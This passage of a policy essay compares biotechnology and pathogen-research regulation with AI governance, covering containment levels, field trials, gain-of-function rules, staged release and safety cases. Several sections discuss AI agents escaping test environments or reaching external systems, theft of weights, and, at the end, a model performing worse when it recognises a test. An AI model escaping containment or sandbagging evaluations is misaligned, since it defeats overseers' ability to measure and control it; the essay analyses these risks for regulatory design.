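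The hazard was therefore probably small for the experiments for which NIH relaxed the rules. The same reasoning barely applies to the experiments it barred or kept under strict containment, because nobody ran those in large numbers under weak containment. A mild or delayed illness could also have gone undetected if no doctor connected it with a laboratory.

### Safety levels for AI models

The modern biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, closely resemble P1 to P4. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them, requiring stronger security and safeguards against misuse as models became more capable. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections, much as NIH had required strict containment for monkey DNA because it could not rule out a hazard.

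Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It still compares models with named capability thresholds, and in June it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the one for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. NIH made no such exception in 1976. An experiment that needed an EK3 strain had to wait for one, even if a foreign laboratory was ahead. NIH could insist on this partly because it funded so much of the research and other countries were modeling their rules on its own, and no AI company has that kind of influence over its rivals.

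Biologists also assign a risk group to a microbe and a separate biosafety level to the laboratory and its procedures. The same microbe may need a higher biosafety level if a researcher plans to spray it into the air. A single AI safety level can blur this distinction. An AI model's risk similarly depends on what tools it has and how long it works unsupervised, so its safety level should depend on the planned test as well as on the model.

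Containment is harder to achieve with AI. Scientists could weaken K-12 and still use it to copy DNA, because that work didn't require it to survive outside a flask. The skills that make an AI agent useful, such as writing code and operating computers, are also the ones it would need to escape. Unlike a bacterium, an agent can find misconfigured security controls while working on its task. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached external computer systems during tests.

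NIH could tolerate 100 surviving bacteria because it expected their descendants to die out within days, whereas one stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and doesn't degrade over time. A "1 in 100 million" standard makes sense for bacteria that escape independently of one another, but a single software flaw could let every agent in a test escape at once.

### Experiments that could loosen the rules

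The AI equivalent of the mouse study would give a feared outcome every reasonable chance to happen in a place where it could do no harm. To find out whether a model helps amateurs with dangerous laboratory work, researchers could give half of a group of volunteers a version with its refusals removed, then compare the two halves on harmless tasks that need similar skills. To find out whether agents will leave a test environment, researchers could place it inside a second sealed environment, with no connection to real systems, and count how often agents enter the outer one.

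NIH commissioned experiments on the risks of recombinant DNA after scientists had publicly stated their fears, and it ran the most important one in its own facility. A government institute could do the same for AI, and should publish in advance which results would lead to looser restrictions and which to tighter ones. It should also bring in people who study real crimes and computer intrusions, since AI researchers may misjudge those dangers as molecular biologists misjudged how well bacteria survive.

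A reassuring result about an AI model would not hold for as long as NIH's did. K-12 is much the same organism today as it was in 1979, so one set of experiments could support decades of lighter rules. A study of one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor, or about the same model with better tools. Regulators could relax the conditions on the tested model, but they would have to repeat the experiments before extending the same terms to a more capable one.

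## Releasing engineered organisms into the environment

A living organism can multiply after its release, unlike a solvent, which becomes more dilute as it spreads down a river. If one bacterium divided unchecked every two hours, it would have about a trillion descendants in a little over three days. In its 1976 environmental statement, NIH warned that a dangerous organism might establish itself outdoors, and that "[s]ubsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent."

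Cold, lack of food or competition from established microbes usually stops an engineered organism from spreading outdoors. NIH could rely on this for its weakened laboratory bacteria, which only had to work inside a flask. But an organism that protects crops or cleans up soil has to survive outdoors to be useful, so regulators need to predict how far it will spread and what it will do there.

### The ice-minus lawsuit

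The bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* is common on leaves. Many strains make a protein that helps ice crystals form, which worsens frost damage. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They hoped the altered bacteria, known as "ice-minus", would occupy the leaves of young crops and keep out the natural strains.

In September 1982 the scientists asked NIH for permission to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans at six sites. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (D.C. Circuit, 1985), NIH's advisers raised questions about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. They voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions, but the director postponed the decision. After the scientists cut the plan to one site, the advisers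 backed it 19 to 0, and the director approved it in June 1983.

Three environmental groups and two individuals sued that September. They argued that NIH had broken the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions. A judge halted the field trial a week before it was due to start in May 1984, and the appeals court upheld that order in 1985.

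The court objected mainly to NIH's treatment of dispersal, which in the record consisted of one sentence taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. NIH conceded that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away, but said that few would be alive and that natural processes would limit their survival. The court held that NIH also had to consider what those few might do.

That demand is fair for anything that reproduces, since a few organisms that escape may multiply. But the court did not find that ice-minus was dangerous, and it lifted a broader ban on NIH's approval of other releases. NIH might have answered the objection by noting that similar bacteria without the ice protein already existed in nature.

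### Two small fields in California

EPA handled a similar product more thoroughly. Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company, wanted to spray strawberries with its altered bacteria, called Frostban. EPA reviewed the plan under the federal pesticide law and granted permits in November 1985. EPA (1985) explained that the bacteria had no competitive advantage over the natural ones, did not cause plant disease, and would drift onto neighbouring plants in far smaller numbers than the bacteria already there. The plot could cover only 0.2 acres, with a 15-metre strip of bare soil required around it. A federal court upheld the decision the following March, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

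The company then turned out to have injected the bacteria into trees on its own roof without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Will Probe Test of Bacteria Created in Lab* reports that EPA had believed those tests were indoors. An official pointed out that birds or insects could have carried the bacteria away. EPA fined the company $13,000 and temporarily suspended its permit.

The company finally sprayed its strawberries on 24 April 1987, hours after vandals had pulled up many of the plants. Five days later, Lindow's team planted treated potatoes on a half-acre plot at Tulelake, near the Oregon border. Lindow (1989), in *Release and Behavior of Recombinant Bacteria in Field Studies*, reports that before the trial the team had compared the altered bacteria with their parent strains on about 65 plant species and found no difference in how well they survived. The team then took some 80,000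 samples over the summer. Very few bacteria travelled more than 10 metres, and the team never detected the altered strains on plants outside the plot.

The treated potatoes suffered less frost damage. At the end of the season, the team burned the tops of the plants and sterilised the tubers with steam, and could then find no altered bacteria on the site. Lindow had an interest in a good result, but EPA required the monitoring and received about 400 pages of data from it. EPA and California officials took their own samples at the strawberry plot.

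The trials are good evidence that laboratory tests can predict how a slightly altered leaf bacterium will behave in a small field. They are weaker evidence about microbes with new abilities, because both groups had only removed a gene.

### The Coordinated Framework

The White House had meanwhile decided which agencies should review such products. Its 1986 *Coordinated Framework* claimed that existing laws together gave the agencies basic authority over biotechnology research and products. Under those laws, the EPA would review engineered pesticides and industrial microbes, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would handle organisms that might harm plants, and the FDA would cover food and medicines. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* says the policy was based on the assumption that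 genetic engineering posed no special risks of its own.

Critics doubted that laws written for other products would suit engineered organisms. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that Congress had designed them for finished products instead of scientific research. She added that TSCA's definition of a "chemical substance" might not cover a living organism, and that the plant pest law applied only if an organism harmed plants. Jeremy Rifkin, whose foundation had led the ice-minus lawsuit, wanted the system overhauled. So did Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund, although she thought regulators could judge releases case by case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*.

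The framework let agencies act without waiting for Congress, but it also held them to the limits of older laws. The developers of an American chestnut tree engineered to tolerate a fungal blight hope it will spread through forests. USDA applied a narrow test before exempting the tree from its biotechnology rules in August 2026. It found the tree unlikely to pose a greater "plant pest risk" than an ordinary chestnut, according to Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered For Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026).

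### EPA's separate application for field tests

EPA treats microorganisms as chemical substances under TSCA. A company that wants to sell a new one must send the agency a Microbial Commercial Activity Notice at least 90 days beforehand, much like a premanufacture notice for a chemical. For a field test, it can instead file a TSCA Experimental Release Application at least 60 days before the test begins, as EPA's *Filing a Biotechnology Submission under TSCA* explains.

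Suppose a company has engineered a bacterium to digest spilled diesel in soil. To review a notice for commercial use, EPA would want to know how long the bacterium survives in real soil and how far rain carries it. The company can estimate both in a greenhouse but can check them only outdoors. A separate application for a field test lets EPA approve one small plot, with a buffer and a monitoring plan, before the company seeks to use the bacterium commercially at many sites.

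Companies that keep their microbes indoors face lighter rules. EPA exempts certain contained uses from the full commercial notice, including some that grow *E. coli* K-12 in closed tanks. Tank operators try to prevent leaks, whereas a field test deliberately releases trillions of live cells outdoors.

The definition of "new" excludes some engineered microorganisms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a microorganism is new if it is "intergeneric", meaning someone has combined genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). Ice-minus would not count, because its makers only deleted DNA. The pesticide law covered ice-minus, but a similar organism with an industrial use could avoid review as a new microorganism.

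### USDA's exemptions and the 2024 ruling

A 2020 USDA rule exempted engineered plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, and replaced the old petition process with a quicker review. A federal court in California struck down the whole rule on 2 December 2024. The judge found fault with how USDA had made the rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

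The ruling applied only to future decisions. APHIS (2024), the USDA branch that runs the programme, announced that its earlier confirmations of exemption remained valid. A company with a confirmation letter from November 2024 could therefore keep its exemption, while a rival that applied a month later with the same kind of plant had to use the old process.

Those pre-2020 rules were still in force in late November 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026). They usually apply when a developer engineers a plant with DNA from a plant pest or uses a plant pest to carry genes into it. The developer must get a permit before planting outdoors or, for some lower-risk plants, notify USDA. It can later petition USDA to lift the restrictions.

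USDA plans to relax this system. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that in June USDA sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt products it had already reviewed, as well as plants and microbes that EPA already regulates. Developers now need a new petition for each new insertion of a gene, even if the resulting product is the same, and APHIS says the rule would end these repeat petitions. In May USDA had also asked for ideas on a broader replacement for the system.

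### Europe's step-by-step principle

The EU's Directive 2001/18 sets out the principle that developers of engineered organisms should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if the results of earlier ones indicate that it is safe. A developer might go from a greenhouse to a fenced plot, then to several farms in different climates, and then apply to sell the seed. Field trials and sales need separate consents, and the seller must keep monitoring the crop.

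The principle gives each trial a purpose, but good results do not guarantee permission. Member states often oppose engineered crops for reasons that a field trial cannot settle, and for years EU farmers have grown only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. Developers who expect a refusal regardless of the results have little reason to pay for trials.

Newer techniques such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, have put more pressure on the system. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the directive's requirements cover plants edited this way. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on a regulation that divides these plants into two categories. Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also produce would avoid most of the rules for engineered organisms once a regulator had confirmed their category.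 Other edited plants, including all herbicide-tolerant ones, would still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The regulation would apply two years after it enters into force, so the older directive still governs these plants in 2026.

### Method or trait?

Regulators disagree about whether to review an organism because of how it was made or because of what it can do. The ice-minus dispute shows why a rule based on method can look absurd. Baskin (1987) reports in *Testing The Future* that while the courts held up the engineered strains, Lindow and the Oakland company field-tested frost-fighting bacteria they had made with older methods. Breeders had long used chemicals and radiation to mutate microbes. Those methods are cruder and less predictable than deleting one gene, but the law barely regulated them.

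USDA's experience supports the critics of method-based rules. In its May 2026 request for ideas, quoted by Bergeson & Campbell, USDA said its reviews had not revealed "a materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants and microbes. Developers can also avoid a method-based rule by changing the method. In 2011 USDA decided it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because the company had shot the genes into the plant's cells without using any plant pest.

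Supporters of method-based rules reply that an official can learn from a short form how someone made a plant, but may need years of trials to learn whether it will become a weed. A rule based on traits also requires regulators to know which traits to worry about. Genetic engineering can combine genes from species that would never interbreed, so breeders' long experience with ordinary crops may be a poor guide to the result.

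Canada shows that a trait-based rule is workable. It reviews plants with novel traits even if a breeder produced them with radiation or ordinary crosses. This treats similar risks alike, though developers have to judge for themselves whether a trait is novel. It is probably best to use the production method to decide who must notify the regulator, and the traits to decide who faces a full review. A compute threshold for AI models is also a rule about method, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

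### Staged access and published weights

AI developers already release models in stages. OpenAI published four versions of its language model GPT-2 between February and November 2019, from smallest to largest, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. Companies that host their own models can give access first to invited testers, then to paying customers and then to the public, and they can withdraw it at any point.

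Under a step-by-step rule, the developer would have to state before each stage what it would measure and which result would stop the expansion. For example, it might give 5,000 customers an agent that can spend money, and agree to admit no more if the rate of unauthorised purchases exceeded a set limit. At present, developers mostly decide for themselves when to expand access, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

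Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI counterpart to releasing an organism. A developer cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, whereas Lindow could burn his potato plants. But weights do not copy themselves as organisms do, and a large model needs expensive hardware to run. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers examine a model more fully than a hosted service does, and lets a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company.

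EPA's reasoning about Frostban suggests a sensible test for publishing AI models. The agency compared the altered bacteria with the natural ones already on nearby plants, and a regulator could compare a new model with those that anyone can already download. If the new model adds no dangerous ability, blocking it would achieve little. But the comparison needs a fixed baseline. Otherwise, each developer could publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and the small increases could add up to a large one.

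### Harms too large for a small trial

NIH's advisers had asked about rainfall because bacteria that help ice form may also help clouds produce rain. Lindow could not test this on half an acre of potatoes, which is too small an area to have a measurable effect on the weather. If the bacteria did affect rainfall, nobody would find out until farmers had treated a very large area.

In 2003 American farmers began planting maize engineered to make a protein poisonous to rootworms, a serious pest. By 2009 some fields in Iowa had rootworms that could survive the protein, because farmers had grown the same maize there year after year and the surviving insects had bred. A one-season trial on a small plot would have shown only that the maize worked.

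Small trials of AI models can miss rare users as well as slow effects. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model to plan a serious attack. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen people has about a 1% chance of including such a user, while a public launch to 10 million people would reach about 100 of them. Real trials are even less likely to include one, because developers choose testers they trust. Other harms occur only at scale. For example, thousands of investors who rely on the same model might all sell at once, which a trial with 50 of them could not reveal.

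Larger stages reduce this problem for a hosted model, but publishing a model's weights is harder to approach gradually. Even a year of hosted use by millions of people shows only how they behave while the company filters their requests and can close their accounts. Publishing the weights removes those controls, so the last stage would expose the public to uses that no earlier stage had tested.

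## Reviewing pathogen experiments whose results are unknown

Steven Lindow could study his altered bacteria in a greenhouse before he planted any potatoes. The reviewer of a pathogen experiment may be unable to study the organism that causes concern, because it will exist only if the experiment succeeds. The reviewer therefore has to judge a forecast of the result. Waiting for the result would settle the question, but the laboratory would then already have the virus.

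Most of the disputes concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe to give it a new ability or enhance an existing one. Much of this work is harmless. The controversial experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Supporters hope to learn which changes in a natural virus should alarm health officials. Opponents fear that the experiments could start an outbreak.

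### The 2011 influenza papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

No federal policy had required a special review before the work began, so the argument started only when the papers reached *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011, a federal advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. After seeing revised versions, the board reversed its advice in March 2012. Both papers appeared within months. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year.

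The board had no good option by that stage. Publishing the details might help a terrorist, and withholding them might keep useful warning signs from the people who monitor bird flu. Before the experiments began, reviewers could have considered whether anyone should do them.

### From a list of pathogens to a review panel

In March 2012 the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results somebody could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Agencies had to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty. The list made checking quick, but it left out all coronaviruses, including the one that causes SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2003.

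In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such work. NIH would refer a proposal to a department panel if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen with an enhanced ability to cause a pandemic.

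The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). Few projects may have been dangerous enough to qualify for review, but the definition of qualifying research was also narrow and exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it to the panel, and outsiders could not easily check the proposals that NIH did not refer.

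### The 2024 policy and its replacement

A broader policy with two categories of research followed in May 2024. Category 1 covered research that could produce results open to misuse, and it applied to a much longer list of pathogens and toxins. Category 2 covered research likely to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and required review by the funding department as well as by the university and the funding agency. As Reason points out, the agencies would still have decided which experiments qualified for the tougher review.

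The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (United States Government, 2024), and NIH planned to apply it from that day (NIH, 2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order. The order paused federally funded research that could make a pathogen more dangerous and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new funding applications for dangerous gain-of-function work (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June, it ended support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

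The new *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, arrived more than ten months late. It replaces all the earlier policies and drops the list of pathogens. It names seven outcomes, such as easier spread, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. It sorts projects by how likely they are to produce one of those outcomes with "significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

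| How the research relates to a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks it, achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it | Prohibited |
| Could potentially result in it | Allowed only after an independent panel's review |
| Neither | Allowed without the panel, but the researcher must keep checking |

The 2017 reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if they thought the benefits justified it and the safeguards were adequate. The new panel must instead ensure that a borderline project will not become a prohibited one, which may mean changing the experiment. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

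The policy has been issued, but as of December 2026 the 2025 suspension probably still governs most of the affected work. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects must wait until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the panel. The panel was due by 18 October and the guidance for institutions by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy but mentions no agency guidance.

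### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

The policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 all relied on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". The 2026 policy switches to "has the potential", but defines it in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for the older phrase. An outcome meets the definition if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are not confident that it will happen. The definition excludes outcomes that they consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

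The researcher applying for funding applies this test first and must attest to the answer in writing. A university official certifies the application. If the project might qualify, a university committee of at least five specialists helps the researcher weigh its risks and benefits. The funding agency can overrule a researcher who concluded that the project doesn't qualify. The federal panel should make its recommendation within 90 days. The people making these assessments would normally rely on their own judgement and on published results for related pathogens, much as EPA relies on analogues.

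The policy sets no numerical thresholds for these risks. Suppose five virologists put the chance of a dangerous result at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. A cautious committee could call that a substantial risk and refuse the project, while a more relaxed one could decide that most of the experts thought the outcome unlikely. Whether a project is banned or reviewed now depends on the distinction between "substantial" and "non-trivial" risk, but the policy defines only "non-trivial".

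A test based mainly on likelihood can also miss a large total risk. If laboratories run 1,000 experiments and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a pandemic virus, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, even though every researcher could correctly call the outcome highly unlikely. The government could reduce this problem by lowering the likelihood threshold for pathogens that could do the most damage, as EPA does when it refuses low-volume exemptions for persistent chemicals.

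The word "seeks" is easier to apply than either measure of likelihood, because a grant proposal normally states what the scientists hope to find out. That wording would have covered the 2011 influenza work without requiring reviewers to forecast anything. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson, who favours tight controls, reads the new policy as prohibiting such experiments.

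### Unexpected results

Research can also become prohibited while it is under way. The ban covers work that "achieves" a listed outcome, so an approved project could fall under it as soon as a test result came back. The researcher must then stop immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

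NIH had set a similar condition in 2016. It let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan, continue its work if it agreed to stop and report to NIH when any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice became sicker than expected. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. NIH also said that the viruses in that research could not have been the source of the virus that causes COVID-19 because they were too distantly related to it.

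The 2016 condition was clearer than the 2026 one because it named a measurement and a limit. But it still depended on the organisation running the research to notice the result and interrupt its own project. The new penalties give researchers more reason to report, but punishing a failure to recognise a result may also discourage them from running tests that could reveal it. A separate rule protecting anyone who reports promptly would help.

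### Four objections to the policy

The most common complaint is that researchers classify their own projects. Molecular biologist Alina Chan argued for a binding standard, written and enforced by people other than the scientists and their funders, in a New York Times essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. She also cites a review that found roughly 300 laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, probably an undercount because reporting is voluntary.

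Supporters of self-classification can reply that the person who designed an experiment knows it best, and that a central office could not read every biology proposal closely. The 2026 policy adds a check by letting the panel audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers reported no concern, but it sets no minimum, so the panel could audit none. Requiring audits of even 5% would let the government estimate how often researchers are wrong to report no concern.

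The ban does not cover privately funded work. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research and report each year any dangerous projects with non-federal funding. A company with no federal money has no duties under the policy, though the government strongly encourages it to comply and warns it about its eligibility for future grants. The government concedes that it needs legislation to close the gap. Attaching conditions to grants was still a reasonable place to start, since the president could do it without Congress, and NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines also began as conditions on grants.

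Even some scientists who support tighter regulation think the new wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One listed outcome, altering the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, could describe much of ordinary virology. Whether the policy covers a project may therefore depend on how a committee reads "significant negative societal consequences". But a precise list can miss pathogens that need review, as the omission of coronaviruses showed. Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. The agencies could keep the broad definition and publish examples of projects that fall inside and outside it.

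The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will hinder useful research. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also fear that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks. The government can reply that the policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other essential medical products, and that it allows a 30-day review in an emergency. That answer is weaker while the suspension lasts, because the panel that would normally review a borderline vaccine project does not yet exist.

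### Training runs as experiments

The pathogen policy applies to AI only as a tool for biology. If a scientist designs a virus with an AI model and proposes to make it, the usual tests apply. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

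A large training run nevertheless resembles the experiments the policy was written to control. The run could create a model that can break into computer networks, and the developer may be unable to predict whether it will. Forecasts based on smaller models help, but they are least accurate for individual abilities.

The "reasonably anticipated" test would not work well as a filter for frontier training runs. It singles out a small group of virology experiments because most have no realistic chance of producing a pandemic virus. But developers train frontier models to be better at programming, and good programmers can often find security flaws, so experts would probably see a non-trivial likelihood of dangerous hacking ability in every run. A ban modelled on the pathogen policy would then stop frontier development altogether, while a review requirement would cover every run. Experts' forecasts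 would be more useful for deciding what precautions each run needs.

AI developers have an advantage over virologists because they can save a copy of the model at any point, test it while training continues, and return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to rely on one forecast made at the start. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities whenever its effective computation (training computation adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, even partway through training. OpenAI's first safety framework, published the same year, set the interval at a doubling. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as an amount of computation or a stage of development.

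If a developer tests a model a quarter of the way through a training run, a rule that requires testing after each fourfold increase in computation would not require another test until the end. Computation is a poorer guide to ability during reinforcement learning, so at that stage it would be better to test after a fixed number of days or whenever the developer gives the model a new tool.

### Safety cases for training

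California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down promptly. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Britain made the operators of offshore oil platforms write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator has to accept the argument before the platform can operate.

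Suppose a developer has finished the first stage of training and wants to spend two months teaching the model to complete long programming jobs. Its safety case could cover four points:

1. what the current model can do, and what it might be able to do after two months
2. which computers, accounts and outside networks it could reach during training
3. how staff would notice an attempt to get past those limits
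4. which results would make them stop the run

The developer would have much better evidence at this point than before training, because it could test the partly trained model. But the argument should not depend on the forecast alone, since the barriers still have to hold if the model turns out to be a better hacker than anyone expected.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI developer could just as easily assume that a run is safe because the previous one caused no trouble. If the developer also approves its own safety case, the safeguard is no stronger than a virologist's attestation. An outside reviewer should be able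 to question the evidence and refuse permission to continue.

### Harm before release

AI developers must already report incidents, but these duties differ from the pathogen rule in what triggers them and whether they require work to stop.

| Rule | Trigger | Must work stop? | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pathogen policy, 2026 | Research may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function | Yes, at once | 24 hours |
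| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as a major cybersecurity breach | Not automatically | 5 days for a major breach |

The difference in triggers matters more than the difference in deadlines. Most incidents on California's list involve injury or other harm that has already happened, whereas a virologist must report a pathogen's dangerous ability before anyone falls ill. A comparable AI rule would apply when a model in training got past a barrier or passed a specified test of hacking skill. The developer would have to stop the run, preserve the records and tell the regulator within a day, even if the model had done no damage.

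A rule that begins at release would come too late to prevent some of the harm from a virus or an AI agent, because either can cause harm far beyond the laboratory before anyone offers a product for sale. Congress could leave chemical research almost unregulated because a few litres of solvent K endanger mainly the chemists who handle them. The AI agents that reached external computer systems in 2026 did so during tests. A thief could also steal the weights of an unreleased model, or its developer could use the model for months to write the company's own software.

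SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are useful for models a company uses for a long time, but a reinforcement-learning run can begin and end between two of them. The regulator would need notice before the run starts, and the developer would need to know in advance whom to call if it goes wrong.

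## Whether an AI capability is a fixed property of a model

If solvent K passes a 90-day inhalation study in rats, EPA can rely on the result for years, because next year's drums will contain the same molecule. A test of an AI model may go out of date much sooner. Somebody may write a better prompt, connect the model to a new tool or let it work for ten times as long, and the model may then complete a task that it failed in the test. Critics can turn this into an objection to the whole comparison with chemicals:

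1. Reviewing a chemical before sale works because the substance keeps its properties.
2. An AI model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time, all of which can change after release.
3. A test before release therefore does not settle what the model can do.

### Poisons and germs depend on circumstances too

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of its surroundings, and relational if having it depends on something else. The number of carbon atoms in a solvent's molecule is intrinsic. Being the cheapest solvent on the market is relational, because a solvent can lose that property when a competitor cuts prices.

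Toxicity depends on the dose, the route into the body and the species, so it is not intrinsic, as the objection assumes. One gram of paracetamol relieves an adult's headache, while 15 grams at once can destroy the liver. The gut absorbs very little metallic mercury, but the lungs absorb most inhaled mercury vapour. Some flea treatments for dogs contain enough of the insecticide permethrin to kill a cat.

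Infectious disease depends even more on circumstances. Pirofski and Casadevall (2012), in *What is a pathogen?*, argue that a microbe can cause disease only in a susceptible host. Most people carry the yeast *Candida* without harm, but it can make a patient with a weak immune system seriously ill. Sometimes the patient's immune response does the damage, as in toxic shock syndrome. Pirofski and Casadevall's damage-response framework therefore describes disease by the damage to the host, which it treats as the joint result of host and microbe. Nosanchuk (2025), in *A quarter century with the Pirofski–Casadevall damage response framework*, reports that researchers use the framework to study complex and newly emerging infections.

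The framework replaced an older view, associated with the bacteriologist Robert Koch, that virulence was a stable property of the microbe. According to *Manipulation of host response and trajectory of parasite survival*, the AIDS epidemic exposed the weakness of that view when a fungus that doctors had considered harmless began killing patients whose immune systems had failed. Pirofski and Casadevall trace the same pattern back to the 1950s, when organ transplants, implanted devices and drugs that suppress immunity made patients vulnerable to microbes that had rarely caused disease, even though the microbes had not changed. Connecting an existing AI model to a new tool can similarly make it more dangerous without changing the model itself.

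Because a chemical's properties vary with conditions, chemical review depends on toxicologists knowing which conditions matter. People swallow a chemical, breathe it in or get it on their skin, and human lungs will work in much the same way ten years from now.

### Dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning a property that a thing shows only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) treats being poisonous as a disposition to cause death when swallowed. An AI capability also fits this definition, since a model that can write a computer virus may never do so.

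Most people would call a glass fragile even when it is wrapped in thick packing and would survive a fall. The simplest definition of a disposition such as fragility, that a thing would behave in the relevant way under the relevant conditions, does not cover this case. Philosophers say that the packing "masks" the disposition. A filter that blocks an AI model's answers about explosives masks a capability in much the same way.

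A live wire could be attached to a device that cuts off the current whenever somebody is about to touch the wire. Anyone who tested the wire by touching it would wrongly conclude that it was dead. An AI model that performed worse whenever it recognised a test would mislead its testers in the same way.

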